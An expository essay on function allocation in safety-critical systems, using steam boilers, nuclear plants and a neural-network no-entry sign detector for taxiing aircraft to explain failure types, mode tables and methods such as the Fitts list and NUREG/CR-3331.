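# Function Allocation Between People, Hardware, and Learned and Deterministic Software

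## What function allocation is and how learned parts fail

Function allocation is the step in systems engineering where designers decide which part of a system, whether a person, software or a physical device, performs each function. The choice matters most in systems that can hurt people, such as aircraft, reactors and steam boilers, because each kind of part fails differently and needs different protection. Engineers have long experience with devices that wear out and programs that contain mistakes. Software that learns its behaviour from data fails differently from both, and most safety methods predate it.

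### Functions, modes and safety functions

In a steam boiler, a burner heats water in a closed vessel, the pressure rises, and above some limit the vessel bursts. A function is something the system must do, stated without saying which part does it, such as "keep the pressure below the limit." An operator could perform this function by watching a gauge and turning the burner down, and an electronic controller could do the same. A relief valve, which a spring holds shut until the steam pushes it open, could also perform it. The operator, controller, and valve are each a component, or part, of the system, and the function allocation is the recorded decision about which of them performs the function.

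*A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions* (Pulliam, Price and colleagues, 1983), a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, defines a function more precisely, as the capability of certain subsystems to deliver a stated product under stated plant conditions. The product can be material ("produce steam") or informational ("display reactivity data"). A list of equipment cannot replace a list of functions, because one piece of equipment often serves several functions. For example, a reactor's feedwater system helps to generate steam and also, indirectly, to cool the core.

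The "conditions of the plant" in that definition are its modes. A mode is a defined operating condition, such as start-up, normal running or maintenance, that calls for a given set of functions. Boiler testing shows why the definition includes modes. In its 2024 boiler test manual, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) requires two pressure switches on every steam boiler. Each switch shuts off the fuel at a preset limit below the pressure at which the safety valve opens, so in normal running the valve is the last resort. To test the valve, staff close the main steam outlet, bypass both switches and keep firing until the valve lifts. During the test, the valve and the staff standing by take over the function of limiting the pressure from the switches.

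Limiting the pressure is a safety function, one intended to prevent a hazard or limit its harm. Holding the pressure at the value the radiators need is an ordinary control function, even though it concerns the same steam in the same vessel. Ball (2016), in *Pressure Relief Device Inspection*, warns inspectors that relief devices are not designed to control pressure. According to the VA manual, boiler operators tend not to worry about the pressure switches because the safety valve is still there to save them, which leaves only one working layer of a protection designed to have several.

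Designers allocate functions even when they don't notice doing it. Pulliam and colleagues point out that choosing the equipment fixes the allocation, but the hardware doesn't show why that choice was made or what the alternatives were. Out of habit, designers automate whatever is easy to automate, and they tend not to automate the tasks that burden the crew most. A review that some of the same researchers made for the US Department of Defense in 1979–80 found no published case of an orderly, system-wide allocation of control functions, although the department's own regulations required one. The reason for insisting on a written record is that every later fault that reopens the design also reopens the question of who does what.

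### The possible performers

The nuclear industry long treated function allocation as a choice between people and machines. US review guidance defines it as assigning functions to personnel, to automation or to a combination of them, according to *Updating the Function Allocation Technical Bases and Regulatory Guidance* (2025). The best-known aid to that choice is a table of what people and machines each do well, which originated with Paul Fitts in 1951.

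The US rule for advanced reactors has a longer list. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission finalised the rule in March 2026, according to *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* in Nuclear News. *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires an applicant to describe how it will divide the plant's safety functions among people, automation, active devices, passive devices and inherent characteristics of the design. A companion section, *Design requirements*, refers to "appropriate combinations" of the five, and real plants and boilers do combine them.

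The last three items on that list are kinds of hardware, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) distinguished in *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991). An active device needs power, a signal or a force from outside to act. The boiler's fuel shut-off valves are active because they depend on a signal from a pressure switch. A passive device relies on natural laws, the properties of its materials and energy stored within it. The spring-loaded relief valve is passive because the steam that creates the danger also opens the valve. An inherent characteristic eliminates the hazard through a basic choice of material or design. For example, heating a building with electric radiators means there is no steam vessel that could burst.

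One proposal for the 1991 definitions was to call a device passive only if it had no moving parts. This would have excluded check valves, which some of the experts doubted were reliable enough for the label. The group instead defined passive devices by the absence of external inputs, reasoning that "passive" should describe how a device works, not how reliable it is. It then divided passivity into four categories. Spring-loaded relief valves belong to the third, which allows moving mechanical parts. A later IAEA guide to reactor terms still refers readers to this scheme. Under these definitions, a passive device can fail, and only an inherent characteristic cannot, with respect to the one hazard it eliminates.

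Automation needs to be divided further into deterministic and learned parts, a distinction the nuclear rule does not make. A deterministic part follows written rules, such as "if the pressure exceeds the set point, reduce the flame", which others can check against a specification. A learned part gets its behaviour from data. Its developers choose a general mathematical form, often a neural network with very many adjustable values, and a training procedure tunes those values until the outputs match a collection of examples. In a boiler, a learned part might read the pressure from a camera image of the dial. Nobody writes the rule that maps pixels to pressure, so nobody can inspect it line by line.

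### Three kinds of failure

Hardware fails physically. The National Board's *Pressure Relief Devices*, a guide for boiler inspectors, describes how a slow leak can cause scale to build up around a valve's outlet until the valve can no longer operate as designed. Engineers can't predict when a particular valve will stick, but they can count failures per year of service across many similar valves and use that rate to estimate how likely a new one is to fail. They call these random hardware failures and manage them with inspection, replacement and spares.

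Rule-based software fails because someone made a mistake in the specification or the code, not because it wears out. This is called systematic failure, and it happens every time circumstances expose the mistake. Suppose a programmer let the boiler controller treat a broken sensor wire as a reading of zero pressure. The controller will turn the burner up whenever the wire breaks, and a second controller running the same code will do so at the same moment. Finding and correcting the mistake removes that failure from every copy.

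A learned part can fail even when its hardware is intact and its code has no mistakes. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) attributes this to how the part is specified. A conventional component has a written description of what it should do, but a learned component is specified by its training examples, which are always incomplete because no one can collect an example of every possible input. The part interpolates between the examples, sometimes badly. Training also favours common cases over rare ones, and the part can learn coincidental patterns in the data. For example, developers found that one system for telling bears from dogs treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. A wrong output of this sort, from a part working as built, is a statistical failure. Engineers can predict only how often such failures will occur across the inputs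 the part receives.

### Why a repeatable network has a failure probability

Most learned parts in safety work are frozen, meaning that training stops before the part enters service and its internal values never change again. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, Pai (2025) stresses that such a network is deterministic in that the same input always gives the same output, right or wrong. (This sense is wider than the one in "deterministic part", which refers to explicit rules.) It may therefore seem odd to speak of probability here.

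The chance comes from outside, in the inputs. Let $X$ be the set of inputs the part may meet, $f(x)$ its output for input $x$, and $g(x)$ the correct output. Let $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ equal 1 where the part is wrong and 0 where it is right, and let $\Pr_X(x)$ be the relative frequency with which $x$ turns up in service. In this notation, Pai's definition of the failure probability is

$$\Pr(f(x) \neq g(x)) = \sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr\nolimits_X(x).$$

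The formula adds up the frequencies of all the inputs the part gets wrong. For continuous inputs, an integral replaces the sum.

In an invented example, the dial-reading camera's network misreads the dial in exactly two circumstances, when steam has fogged the glass (3% of readings) and when low sun glares off it (1%). Its failure probability is 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.04. If the same camera and network are moved to a damper boiler house, where the glass is foggy for 10% of readings and the glare is unchanged, the failure probability rises to 0.11. Running the network again on the same foggy image does not help, because it will return the same wrong number.

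So the figure describes a part together with a set of conditions. The National Academies describe a common case in which developers train a medical imaging system on patients at a university hospital, and the error rate rises when a hospital with a very different mix of patients adopts it. Pai treats the failure probability as constant only while the distribution of inputs stays stable. The operating domain, the stated range of conditions in which the part is meant to work, therefore matters (aviation documents call it the operational design domain). A careful definition includes how often the conditions occur as well as which ones are allowed. Even then, no one can calculate the sum exactly for a camera image, because neither the input frequencies nor the full set of errors is known, so developers have to estimate it from tests.

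The formula also applies to conventional software. A program with a bug gets some set of inputs wrong, those inputs arrive with some frequency, and software reliability researchers have long used this to calculate a "probability of failure on demand". Learned parts differ in what an engineer can do after finding an error. In rule-based code, the engineer can trace a wrong output to a line that departs from the specification, fix the line, and check the fix. A network has no such line. Retraining it on the image it got wrong may correct that error, but it also changes the outputs for other images, and engineers expect the part to keep making some errors.

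### Numerical targets and development rigour

Aviation practice built the older distinction into its rules. Safety assessors start from an adverse event and set a limit on its average probability, which Pai calls a quantitative safety objective. They then divide that limit among the parts using a fault tree, a diagram showing which combinations of failures lead to the event. Hardware receives a numerical share, but conventional software does not, and recommended practice leaves software errors out of the fault tree. Software instead gets a development assurance level, which sets how rigorously developers must find and correct mistakes. The more severe the event, the lower the permitted probability for hardware and the more demanding the development process for software.

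The split makes sense because engineers can measure how quickly similar parts wear out, but a coding mistake is in every copy of a program until someone finds and removes it. A failure rate for a program would therefore mostly reflect how little its developers knew about the program. Pai notes that the guidelines for airborne software deliberately avoid failure probabilities.

A learned part fits poorly with both the process requirements used for software and the failure-rate targets used for hardware. A team could follow the most demanding process and produce code that runs the network exactly as designed, and the network could still misread foggy dials. A numerical target at least addresses the error that remains. But the usual hardware figure is a rate of physical breakdown that doesn't depend on the device's input, and adding spares improves it. A learned part's error rate changes with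 its inputs, and an identical spare fails on the same images as the original.

Pai expects regulators to require both a rigour level and a numerical objective for learned components, and notes that published guidance does not yet explain how to derive an accuracy requirement from a safety objective. Pai's own fault tree includes a failure probability for the learned component alongside the hardware failures, but leaves out errors in conventional software. Pai acknowledges that this departs from recommended practice, but argues that the arithmetic of fault trees works for any probability, whatever its cause, and that the tree is used only to set requirements. That seems right for setting a failure budget, the highest failure probability a part may have if the whole system is to meet its target. Testing is still needed to determine whether a given network stays within its budget.

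### A warning system for taxiing aircraft

Pai works through the problem using an aircraft emergency braking system adapted from an earlier design. The system warns pilots who are taxiing towards a restricted part of the airport marked by no-entry signs. It could also apply the brakes itself, but Pai considers only the alert. The pilot remains the main safeguard, looking out for signs and slowing down near them, and the alert is an extra layer for when the crew is distracted.

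| Part | What it does | Kind of performer | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Films the scene ahead of the aircraft | Active hardware | Physical fault |
| Pre-processing | Turns the video into images like those used in training | Deterministic software | Coding mistake |
| Sign detector | Marks each image as containing a no-entry sign or not | Learned software | Wrong answer while working as built |
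| Confirmation rule | Counts detections over a short, fixed run of images and confirms a sign if there are enough, in any order | Deterministic software | Mistake in the rule |
| Controller | Sends an alert when the rule confirms a sign | Deterministic software | Mistake in the logic |
| Flight warning system | Presents the alert in the cockpit | Hardware and deterministic software | Physical fault or coding mistake |
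| Pilot | Watches for signs, responds to the alert, slows the aircraft | Person | Distraction |

The table simplifies the sign detector, which is a neural network running on a processor. Besides the network's own errors, the processor can break and the code that runs the network can contain a mistake. For budgeting, Pai treats the pre-processing, the detector and the confirmation rule as a single learned component.

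An earlier safety analysis of the system treated a missing alert as a loss of the alerting function, as if equipment had failed. Pai corrects this by noting that the alert can also fail to come while the braking and flight warning systems are both working, because the network missed the sign in too many of the images for the rule to confirm it.

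## Listing the functions and the modes in which each must work

Engineers can't decide who or what should perform a function, or how reliable the performer has to be, until they have listed what the system must do and in which modes. The mode matters because a missing no-entry alert, for example, is dangerous while the aircraft is taxiing towards a closed taxiway but harmless while it is parked at the gate. To make the list, engineers state the mission, break it into functions, list the modes and the transitions between them, and fill in a table of functions against modes.

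### From the mission to a list of functions

The mission is what the customer wants from the whole system and the limits on it. Pulliam and colleagues give the invented example of a contract to deliver 1,400 megawatts from an existing site in Nebraska by 1994, with limits on cost and on the heat discharged into the river. For the aircraft warning system, the mission might be "keep taxiing aircraft out of no-entry areas."

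Designers split the mission into functions, then split those again. In an example from the UK Ministry of Defence's guide *Functional Safety Analysis*, "control aircraft on the ground" is one of an aircraft's six main functions, and "decelerate aircraft on the ground" is one part of it. Pulliam and colleagues stop splitting a function when designers can match it to equipment, divide its control between people and automation, and describe a workable job for the people. If any of these proves impossible, the function is probably too broad. For instance, if emergency cooling of a reactor turned out to need two quite different sets of equipment, the designers would treat it as two functions. Most systems can be split in several ways, and the best list is the one that helps most with the design decisions.

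Leaving a function off the list does more harm than dividing functions awkwardly. A list of only what the system needs to run would omit most of its safety functions. Analysts would get such a list if they imagined deleting each unit and asked whether the plant could still produce its output. A plant can generate electricity without an emergency power supply, and a boiler can make steam without a relief valve. The UK Ministry of Defence tells analysts to include warnings, functions that people perform, and "subsidiary and non-obvious functions", because they may otherwise miss the associated hazards.

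### How much of the solution to let in

In the method of Pulliam and colleagues, designers propose an engineering solution as soon as they have defined a function, but they describe it in general terms without naming specific equipment. Some systems theorists instead advise designers to "keep the solutions out" of the list by describing each function abstractly, or only by its inputs and outputs, so that no one commits to a technology too early. Pulliam and colleagues call this advice somewhat unrealistic, because people can only think about future capabilities in terms of technology they already know.

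Following the advice lets designers decide whether to use software at all, because analysts study a function before anyone has chosen its performer. "Detect no-entry signs" implies that a person or a camera is looking for signs. "Recognise that the aircraft is approaching a closed area" also allows a deterministic component to compare the aircraft's satellite position with a stored map. The European ATM Master Plan, a plan for modernising air traffic management, includes something similar, automatic braking that stops a taxiing aircraft before a clearance limit such as a lit stop bar. It lists improved satellite positioning among the related elements.

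For modes, however, the reply from Pulliam and colleagues seems right. Designers can word a function without a solution in mind, but they need at least a provisional one to list the modes. They can't list "camera failed", for example, until someone has proposed a camera. They also have to revisit the list whenever the solution changes.

### Drawing the modes and transitions

Pulliam and colleagues start from an imaginary, fully automatic power plant with three states: in place, running and closed. People intervene only to start and stop it. Designers of a real plant then add the other operating states it needs during its life; states for testing, maintenance and refuelling; the ways it can fail or run degraded; and the transitional states between these.

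They record the result as a state-transition diagram, with boxes for states and arrows for the expected changes between them. The outline diagram for a nuclear plant has thirteen groups of states. One is normal power production. Others include test states before and after the plant is broken in, maintenance while it is still producing power in a partly degraded condition, and maintenance during hot and cold shutdown.

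The transitions between states largely determine what controls the plant needs, since a person or a machine has to carry out each one. Failures add more transitions. They can occur in any state or during any transition, so designers list both the failures they expect routinely and those that would be dangerous or costly.

For the warning system, the diagram would run from parked through taxiing, take-off roll, flight, and landing roll, then back to taxiing and parked. Another arrow would lead from take-off roll back to taxiing, for a rejected take-off. The camera can fail in any of these states, so "camera failed" works better as a separate condition that can combine with each of them.

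In *A Taxonomy of the Nuclear Plant Operator's Role*, Kisner, Fullerton and colleagues recommend against writing a new list of reactor operators' functions for each mode. They sort the operators' work into supervising the plant, maintaining equipment and coordinating support activities, and find that all three apply in every mode. In an emergency, operators perform the same functions in a different arrangement and with different goals. For example, safety is usually a constraint on producing power and becomes a goal of its own only in an emergency. Keeping one list for all modes also makes it easy to see where the performer of a function changes.

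### Filling in the table

Pulliam and colleagues first make a table of the plant's subsystems and its states, then group related cells into functions. In their example, the analysts cross out the turbine in the shutdown states because it does nothing then. Across all the states shown, the ventilation system either runs normally or is isolated to contain radiation, so it needs only two sets of entries.

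For each cell that matters, engineers estimate how many points need control, what type of control they need, how often someone must intervene, how complex the task is, how quickly the response must come, and what information it requires. A shorter version records whether the function is needed, who performs it, how fast, and what happens if it is lost.

The consequences of a loss can vary enormously between modes. The UK Ministry of Defence shows this with a data sheet based on ARP4761, the aviation industry's guide to safety assessment, which was last revised in December 2023. The sheet covers an aircraft that can no longer slow down on the ground:

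| Phase | Crew unaware of the loss | Crew aware of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Landing | Catastrophic: the aircraft overruns the runway at high speed | Hazardous: the crew choose a more suitable airport and prepare the occupants |
| Taxiing | Major: low-speed collision with a building, aircraft or vehicle | No safety effect: the crew steer clear of obstacles |

The original sheet labels all four losses "unannunciated", meaning that the crew get no warning, but this must be a slip, because the crew respond to the loss in two of them. In both phases, the loss is less severe when the crew know about it, so telling them that the brakes have failed is also a safety function and needs its own row in the function table.

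Once designers have chosen who or what will perform each function, they need a record that other teams can read. Pulliam and colleagues record six fields for each function: its name and number, the subsystems involved, the plant states, the control requirements, what the equipment does, and what the operator does. Many engineering teams now keep this information in a modelling language such as SysML, which has state diagrams for the modes and an "allocate" link from each function to the part that performs it. Nuclear methods have changed less. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance for checking allocations dates from 2012, and its main technical basis is a 1983 report, according to the commission's review *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (2025).

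### Why the performer changes with the mode

Pulliam and colleagues' worked record covers the ventilation of a building that houses reactor equipment. In normal operation, program logic controls the dampers, the flaps that direct air through the ducts. After a radiation leak or a fire, the operator rearranges the dampers, presumably because the right arrangement depends on where the leak or fire is. The function is still to control air flow, but it now requires a judgement that the program can't make.

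A performer is suitable only if it is working, has the information it needs and can act in time. A change of mode can affect any of these. The review from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission illustrates this with a steam generator tube rupture. In a pressurised-water reactor, hot radioactive water from the core flows through thin metal tubes in a steam generator and boils clean water outside them, producing steam that drives the turbine. If a tube breaks, radioactive water leaks into the clean water and steam.

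The reactor will probably trip automatically, which stops the chain reaction, and if it doesn't, the operator trips it. The operator then follows written procedures to isolate the damaged generator by stopping its main feedwater, closing its main steam isolation valve, closing the drain and blowdown valves, and redirecting auxiliary feedwater to the other generators. Meanwhile, natural circulation cools the core. Hot water rises and cooler water sinks, and this flow carries heat away from the fuel without anyone controlling it.

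| Function | Performer before the rupture | Performer after the rupture |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the chain reaction when necessary | Automatic trip, with the operator as backup | The same |
| Keep radioactive water out of the steam lines | Tube walls | Operator, by closing valves |
| Send feedwater to the generators that can use it | Normal feedwater system | Operator, by redirecting auxiliary feedwater |

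The operator's entries in the last column are a design choice. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* points out that automation could take over the isolation steps and leave the operator free for decisions that need more judgement.

In this example, the review calls natural circulation an inherent safety characteristic, but elsewhere treats it as a passive safety feature. "Passive" fits better because the flow doesn't eliminate the hazard of overheating, so the table needs an entry for loss of flow. Natural circulation can fail, for example, if staff leave a bypass valve closed after maintenance. This mistake occurs in maintenance mode but may go unnoticed until emergency mode, when the plant needs the flow. The table therefore needs another function, "confirm that the cooling path is open", for the transition out of maintenance.

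### A table for the warning system

The warning system's "how fast" entry follows from the aircraft's speed and the time it needs to stop. Pai assumes a maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots (15.4 metres per second), a pilot reaction time of 3 seconds and a maximum deceleration of 6 metres per second squared. From the alert to a standstill, the aircraft travels

$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 15.4 \times 3 + \frac{15.4^2}{2 \times 6} \approx 46 + 20 = 66 \text{ metres}.$$

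The system has to detect signs from as far as 85 metres away. That leaves 19 metres for detection, which the aircraft covers in about 1.2 seconds.

The table below gives the entries for one function, "warn the crew that a no-entry sign is ahead", in four modes. All the entries are illustrative except the 1.2 seconds.

| Mode | Needed? | Who performs it | How fast | If it is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
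| Clear-day taxiing | Yes | The pilot, by looking out, and the sign detector, through the alert | Detection within 1.2 seconds at top taxiing speed | The pilot will usually see the sign, unless distracted |
| Taxiing in poor visibility | Yes | The pilot, at lower speed, with the detector only if its operating domain includes these conditions | Depends on speed and on how far away the sign becomes visible | The pilot may miss the sign as well |
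| Taxiing with the camera failed | Yes | The pilot alone | The crew need to know before they rely on the alert | The aircraft may enter the closed area if the pilot is distracted |
| Take-off roll | No | Nobody | Not applicable | No effect, but a false alert could make the crew abandon the take-off |

Filling in the table reveals two more functions: telling the crew that the camera has failed, and blocking the alert during take-off. Pai concentrates on the learned part and so assumes that the camera works. This assumption is reasonable when setting the learned part's failure budget, but the designers of the whole system still have to plan for a broken camera.

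The last column also depends on the other performers. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) compare three uses of a network that reads airport signs. If it only gives the pilot extra information, a failure has minor effects and the lowest development assurance level they consider, D, is enough. If it triggers cockpit warnings or automatic braking, they propose level C. If it guides an aircraft that taxis by itself, they propose B or A, the most demanding levels. The network does the same task in all three uses, but people provide progressively less protection against its failures.

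### Modes that a learned part adds

If the designers choose the deterministic alternative, which compares the aircraft's satellite position with a map, they need modes for a lost satellite signal and an out-of-date map. Fog, dusk and snow on the sign do not need separate modes because they do not affect the comparison. If the designers use a camera and a neural network instead, anything that changes the image can change the answer, so they have to consider every condition in the network's operating domain as a possible mode.

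These conditions quickly produce many combinations. Dmitriev and colleagues required images from three airports, in four kinds of weather and at four times of day, with three ranges each for the distance to the sign, the height of the camera and its sideways offset. That makes 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,296 combinations. Most of these can share a column in the table, because a condition needs its own column only if it changes an entry. Fog does so when it is too thick for the pilot to rely on the alert.

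Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, derives the learned part's operating domain from the planned use of the whole system, the conditions that system will face and the breakdown of its functions. A team that starts from the table will notice the modes for which it has no images and can then collect some or assign those modes to another performer, whereas a team that starts from the images it already has will define a domain to match them. The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, wants evidence that an AI-based system works safely and reliably within its "declared operational domain", but this evidence does not justify relying on the system outside that domain.

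The requirements in *Runway Sign Classifier* show how easily a mode can be omitted. They cover morning, afternoon, dawn and dusk, but not night. They specify distances of 10 to 16 metres. A pilot using the braking system needs 3 seconds to react, but at 30 knots an aircraft covers 16 metres in about a second, so a detector that worked only at this range would be too late. The requirements also list each type of condition separately, so a set of images could satisfy all of them without including any picture of fog at dusk.

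An engineer can find some missing modes by calculation. If a wet taxiway halved the braking deceleration to 3 metres per second squared, the aircraft would need 40 metres to brake instead of 20. The total stopping distance would be 86 metres, more than the 85 metres at which detection has to begin. At that speed, even a perfect detector or the satellite-based alternative would warn too late. The engineer can then set a lower speed limit for wet conditions.

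The absence of night images is harder to discover. If the developers choose test images from the same list of conditions as the training images, the network can pass every test without receiving a night scene. In service, it will still mark each night image as containing a sign or not, and no equipment fault will appear. The first evidence of the problem may be an unexplained series of missed signs.

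Leaving a mode off the list can also cause false alerts. Pai assumes that the scene contains nothing the network could mistake for a no-entry sign, and acknowledges that leaving out false detections makes the requirements too optimistic. That assumption might not hold at an airport where road signs for drivers are visible from the taxiway.

Pai attributes failures on abnormal inputs to an inadequately defined operating domain, much as aviation practice treats fragile software as a fault in its requirements. This makes the people who write the list of conditions responsible, so designers can address the problem. But no one can list everything that might alter a camera image, so the system also needs a function that recognises when it has left the operating domain. Pai assigns this function to the pre-processing or the wider system design. The pilot could perform it in fog, which is visible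 from the cockpit. On a clear night, however, the pilot would have no reason to suspect that the network had never been trained on night scenes, unless this was in the operating instructions.

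## Assigning functions to people, automation or hardware

Once designers have a table of functions and modes, they have to decide who or what performs each function. The classical methods compare people with machines. They are useful, but most leave out hardware that needs no control, and they rely on engineers knowing in advance how well a machine will perform.

### The Fitts list

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of air traffic control that included eleven statements about what people and machines each do better. De Winter and Dodou reprint and defend this list in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (2011). Six of the statements favour people. The other five favour machines for responding quickly and applying great force smoothly, performing repetitive tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning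 deductively (which includes calculation), and doing many things at once.

Designers who apply the list literally automate every function that machines perform better and give the operator the rest. De Winter and Dodou cite a 1997 review of practitioners' opinions, which found that the list and its variants were still the most widely used technique for allocating functions.

Machines have since caught up with much of the human column:

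| Where people surpassed machines in 1951 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Machines lead, given suitable sensors |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Machines lead on many well-defined tasks, such as recognising faces |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | No clear human lead, since AI agents can plan long tasks and change the plan when a step fails |
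| Storing a lot of information for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Machines lead |
| Reasoning inductively, from examples to a general rule | Machines lead on many tasks |
| Exercising judgement | Disputed |

According to the 1951 report, no one had yet built a machine that reasons inductively. Training a neural network on examples is a form of inductive reasoning. The report also warned that its authors could not foresee what machines would be able to do.

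People still argue about the entry for judgement. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, which staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in December 2025, found wide agreement that people should keep the decisions because machines could not yet develop judgement and expertise. AI improved so much during 2026 that this is a weak basis for an allocation meant to last the life of a reactor. Designers who want a person to make a decision would do better to give a reason that doesn't depend on the state of the technology, such as legal responsibility for the result.

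Engineers need to know what the machine on this particular aircraft can do, which may be far less than the best machine anywhere can do. The sign detector can recognize patterns, an ability listed in the human column, but it lacks the dependability that people associate with the machine column. Unlike a pocket calculator, which gets every sum right, the detector misses some signs, and nobody can list in advance which ones.

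### The critics and a defence

Many critics object to the comparison itself more than to the individual entries. In 1963, Jordan accepted the facts in every version of the list, but argued that once designers describe a person in the same terms as a machine, they can always replace the person with a machine. The comparison therefore leads designers to remove people from the system, when they should treat people and machines as complementary.

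The psychologist James Reason described a similar difficulty as a paradox in 1987. If someone can describe a task exactly, a machine should perform it, but if no one can, the task needs human flexibility. Learned parts are a way out of this paradox. For example, nobody can write down exactly what a no-entry sign looks like in every light, but a network can learn to find one. However, engineers then have no exact description to check the network against.

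Fuld, whose objection was more practical, published "The fiction of function allocation" in 1993 and in 2000 called function allocation "a useful theory but not a practical method". Even so, Kovesdi (2022), in *Addressing Function Allocation for the Digital Transformation of Existing Nuclear Power Plants*, counts Fuld among those who regard the Fitts list as a useful starting point. Kovesdi also describes the "leftover problem", in which engineers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator.

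In 2002, Dekker and Woods criticized the assumption that a machine can take over a person's task and leave everything else as it was, which other researchers had called the substitution myth. Dekker later wrote that using a computer's strengths creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often unexpected ones, rather than replacing a human weakness. For example, a pilot who comes to trust the no-entry alert may look for signs less carefully, which would weaken the main safeguard in exchange for an extra one. Dekker and Woods advised developers to stop asking "who does what" and work on making automation a good team player.

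De Winter and Dodou reply that designers can't use theories of teamwork to decide whether to automate a particular function. They defend the Fitts list as a scientific theory that is simple, easy to understand and broadly right about what designers have automated, which is mostly routine work. They also show that the 1951 report anticipated several later criticisms. For example, it urged "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over when the machines broke down.

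This is fair to the 1951 report, but it abandons the purpose for which many engineers use the list. De Winter and Dodou say such a theory aims to explain or predict allocations, not to guide engineering decisions. By 1962 Fitts was even harsher, calling the attempt to make a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

Dekker and Woods are right about side effects, but designers still have to assign tasks such as closing a valve, and the other people in the control room need to know who will do them. Designers can answer much of the objection by making a provisional allocation, checking how it changes everyone's work, and then revising it, as the more elaborate methods do.

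### Scoring people and machines separately

Comparing people with machines on a single scale doesn't show whether either is good enough. Pulliam and colleagues point out that people and machines can both sort objects by size at low speed, and that neither is well suited to weighing many values against one another. They therefore rate people and automation separately for each function, and plot the function as a point on a decision matrix. The horizontal axis is the expected performance of a person and the vertical axis is that of automation, each running from unsatisfactory to excellent.

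| Person | Automation | Allocation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Acceptable | Automation is mandatory | Cutting off fuel within milliseconds |
| Acceptable | Unacceptable | A person is mandatory | Repairing damaged pipework in a cramped space |
| Acceptable | Clearly better | Automation preferred | Holding a room at a set temperature |
| Clearly better | Acceptable | A person preferred | Tracing an unfamiliar fault |
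| Acceptable | About as good | Free choice | Sorting objects by size at low speed |
| Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Redesign, or include only as a last resort | Flying an aircraft in the early days of aviation |

The sorting and flying examples come from Pulliam and colleagues, and the others are illustrative. Early aviation shows that a function can move across the matrix as technology and training improve.

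Each border of the matrix's free-choice region marks a fixed ratio between the two performers' performance, beyond which the better one is preferred. Pulliam and colleagues give no value for that ratio, or for the lowest acceptable performance, because each axis combines many qualities that nobody knows how to measure on one scale. So the matrix helps a team organise its judgements, but the team still has to make them. The matrix also covers only performance, and cost, law or workforce preferences can justify a different choice.

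### Taking one function through the steps

Pulliam and colleagues turned the matrix into a nineteen-step procedure, which engineers often cite by its report number, NUREG/CR-3331. A small team of engineers and human factors specialists, who study how people work with equipment, considers the functions one at a time. The chair seeks consensus and then decides. Each round of design involves several hundred decisions, so the team spends only a few minutes on each and accepts its best first judgement.

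The ventilation of the reactor equipment building is a good example because the final allocation is known. Program logic controls the ventilation in normal operation, and the operator takes over after a leak or a fire. Pulliam and colleagues do not publish their reasoning for this allocation, so the answers below are a reconstruction.

The team first decides whether automation is mandatory. It is mandatory if the working conditions would harm a person, if the task is beyond human speed or ability, or if law or safety policy requires it. For example, the section on personnel in the Code of Federal Regulations requires new plants that use the rule to indicate automatically when a safety system is bypassed. Ventilation probably meets none of these criteria. Operators control the dampers from a location away from the leak and can presumably do so fast enough.

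Where automation is mandatory, the team next considers whether it is technically feasible. Pulliam and colleagues call it infeasible if no workable engineering approach exists, if it would cost too much or take too long to develop, or if it would not be reliable enough for the function. If mandatory automation is feasible, the team automates the whole function. If not, the team has to divide the function, redefine it or choose different equipment.

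If automation is not mandatory, the team considers whether the function must be assigned to a person. It must be if law or a labour agreement requires a person, if the decision is about what the plant should produce or whether it should run, or if automation is infeasible. The same US rule, for example, requires that licensed operators be able to start a reactor shutdown immediately from their location. The team then checks that a person can perform the function, and sends it back for redesign if not. None of these conditions requires a person for all of ventilation, so ventilation moves to the next step.

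According to *The Allocation of Functions in Man-Machine Systems*, Price and Pulliam's early account of the method, substantial parts of a system usually remain at this point. The team breaks the work in these parts into eight kinds of activity: sensing, monitoring, processing information, interpreting it, storing and retrieving it, making decisions, responding, and controlling. It then estimates how well people and automation would perform the difficult ones.

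This analysis shows that ventilation is too broad to treat as one function, so the team splits it into "keep temperature and air flow steady" and "contain a radiation leak". The first requires constant monitoring and small, routine adjustments. The second requires someone to work out where the radiation is coming from and choose an arrangement of dampers that will not spread it.

Next, the team considers which option it would prefer. It would prefer automation for keeping temperature and air flow steady, because thermostats and program logic do this more reliably than an operator. A team in 1983 would have preferred a person for containing a leak, because control logic could not interpret an unfamiliar pattern of readings.

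If neither performer had a clear advantage, the team could divide the function by activity. Automation might collect the radiation readings and recommend an arrangement of dampers, which the operator would approve or change. Most of the publications in the NRC staff's review favour this kind of partial automation, in which people make the decisions.

Some work may still be unassigned. The team gives suitable tasks to operators who have time, since they are already there and paid for, but avoids giving them trivial or demeaning ones. It may take tasks back from automation if operators would otherwise lose track of what the plant is doing. The team assigns whatever is left based on cost, consistency with earlier designs, and the preferences of the crew, managers and designers.

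Few functions end up entirely human or entirely automatic. When the team gives a function to a person, it also specifies the automatic support that person needs. For example, an operator who has to contain a leak needs alarms, air-flow data and forecasts of how the readings will change. The team also considers whether automation could keep the plant stable if the operator failed to act.

When the team automates a function, it specifies what remains for a person to do. In the ventilation example, the operator still has to recognise abnormal conditions and change the thermostat settings with the seasons. According to the published record, the operator changes the settings by telephoning a colleague in the plant. Finally, the team writes down what the automation must achieve, before choosing the hardware or software.

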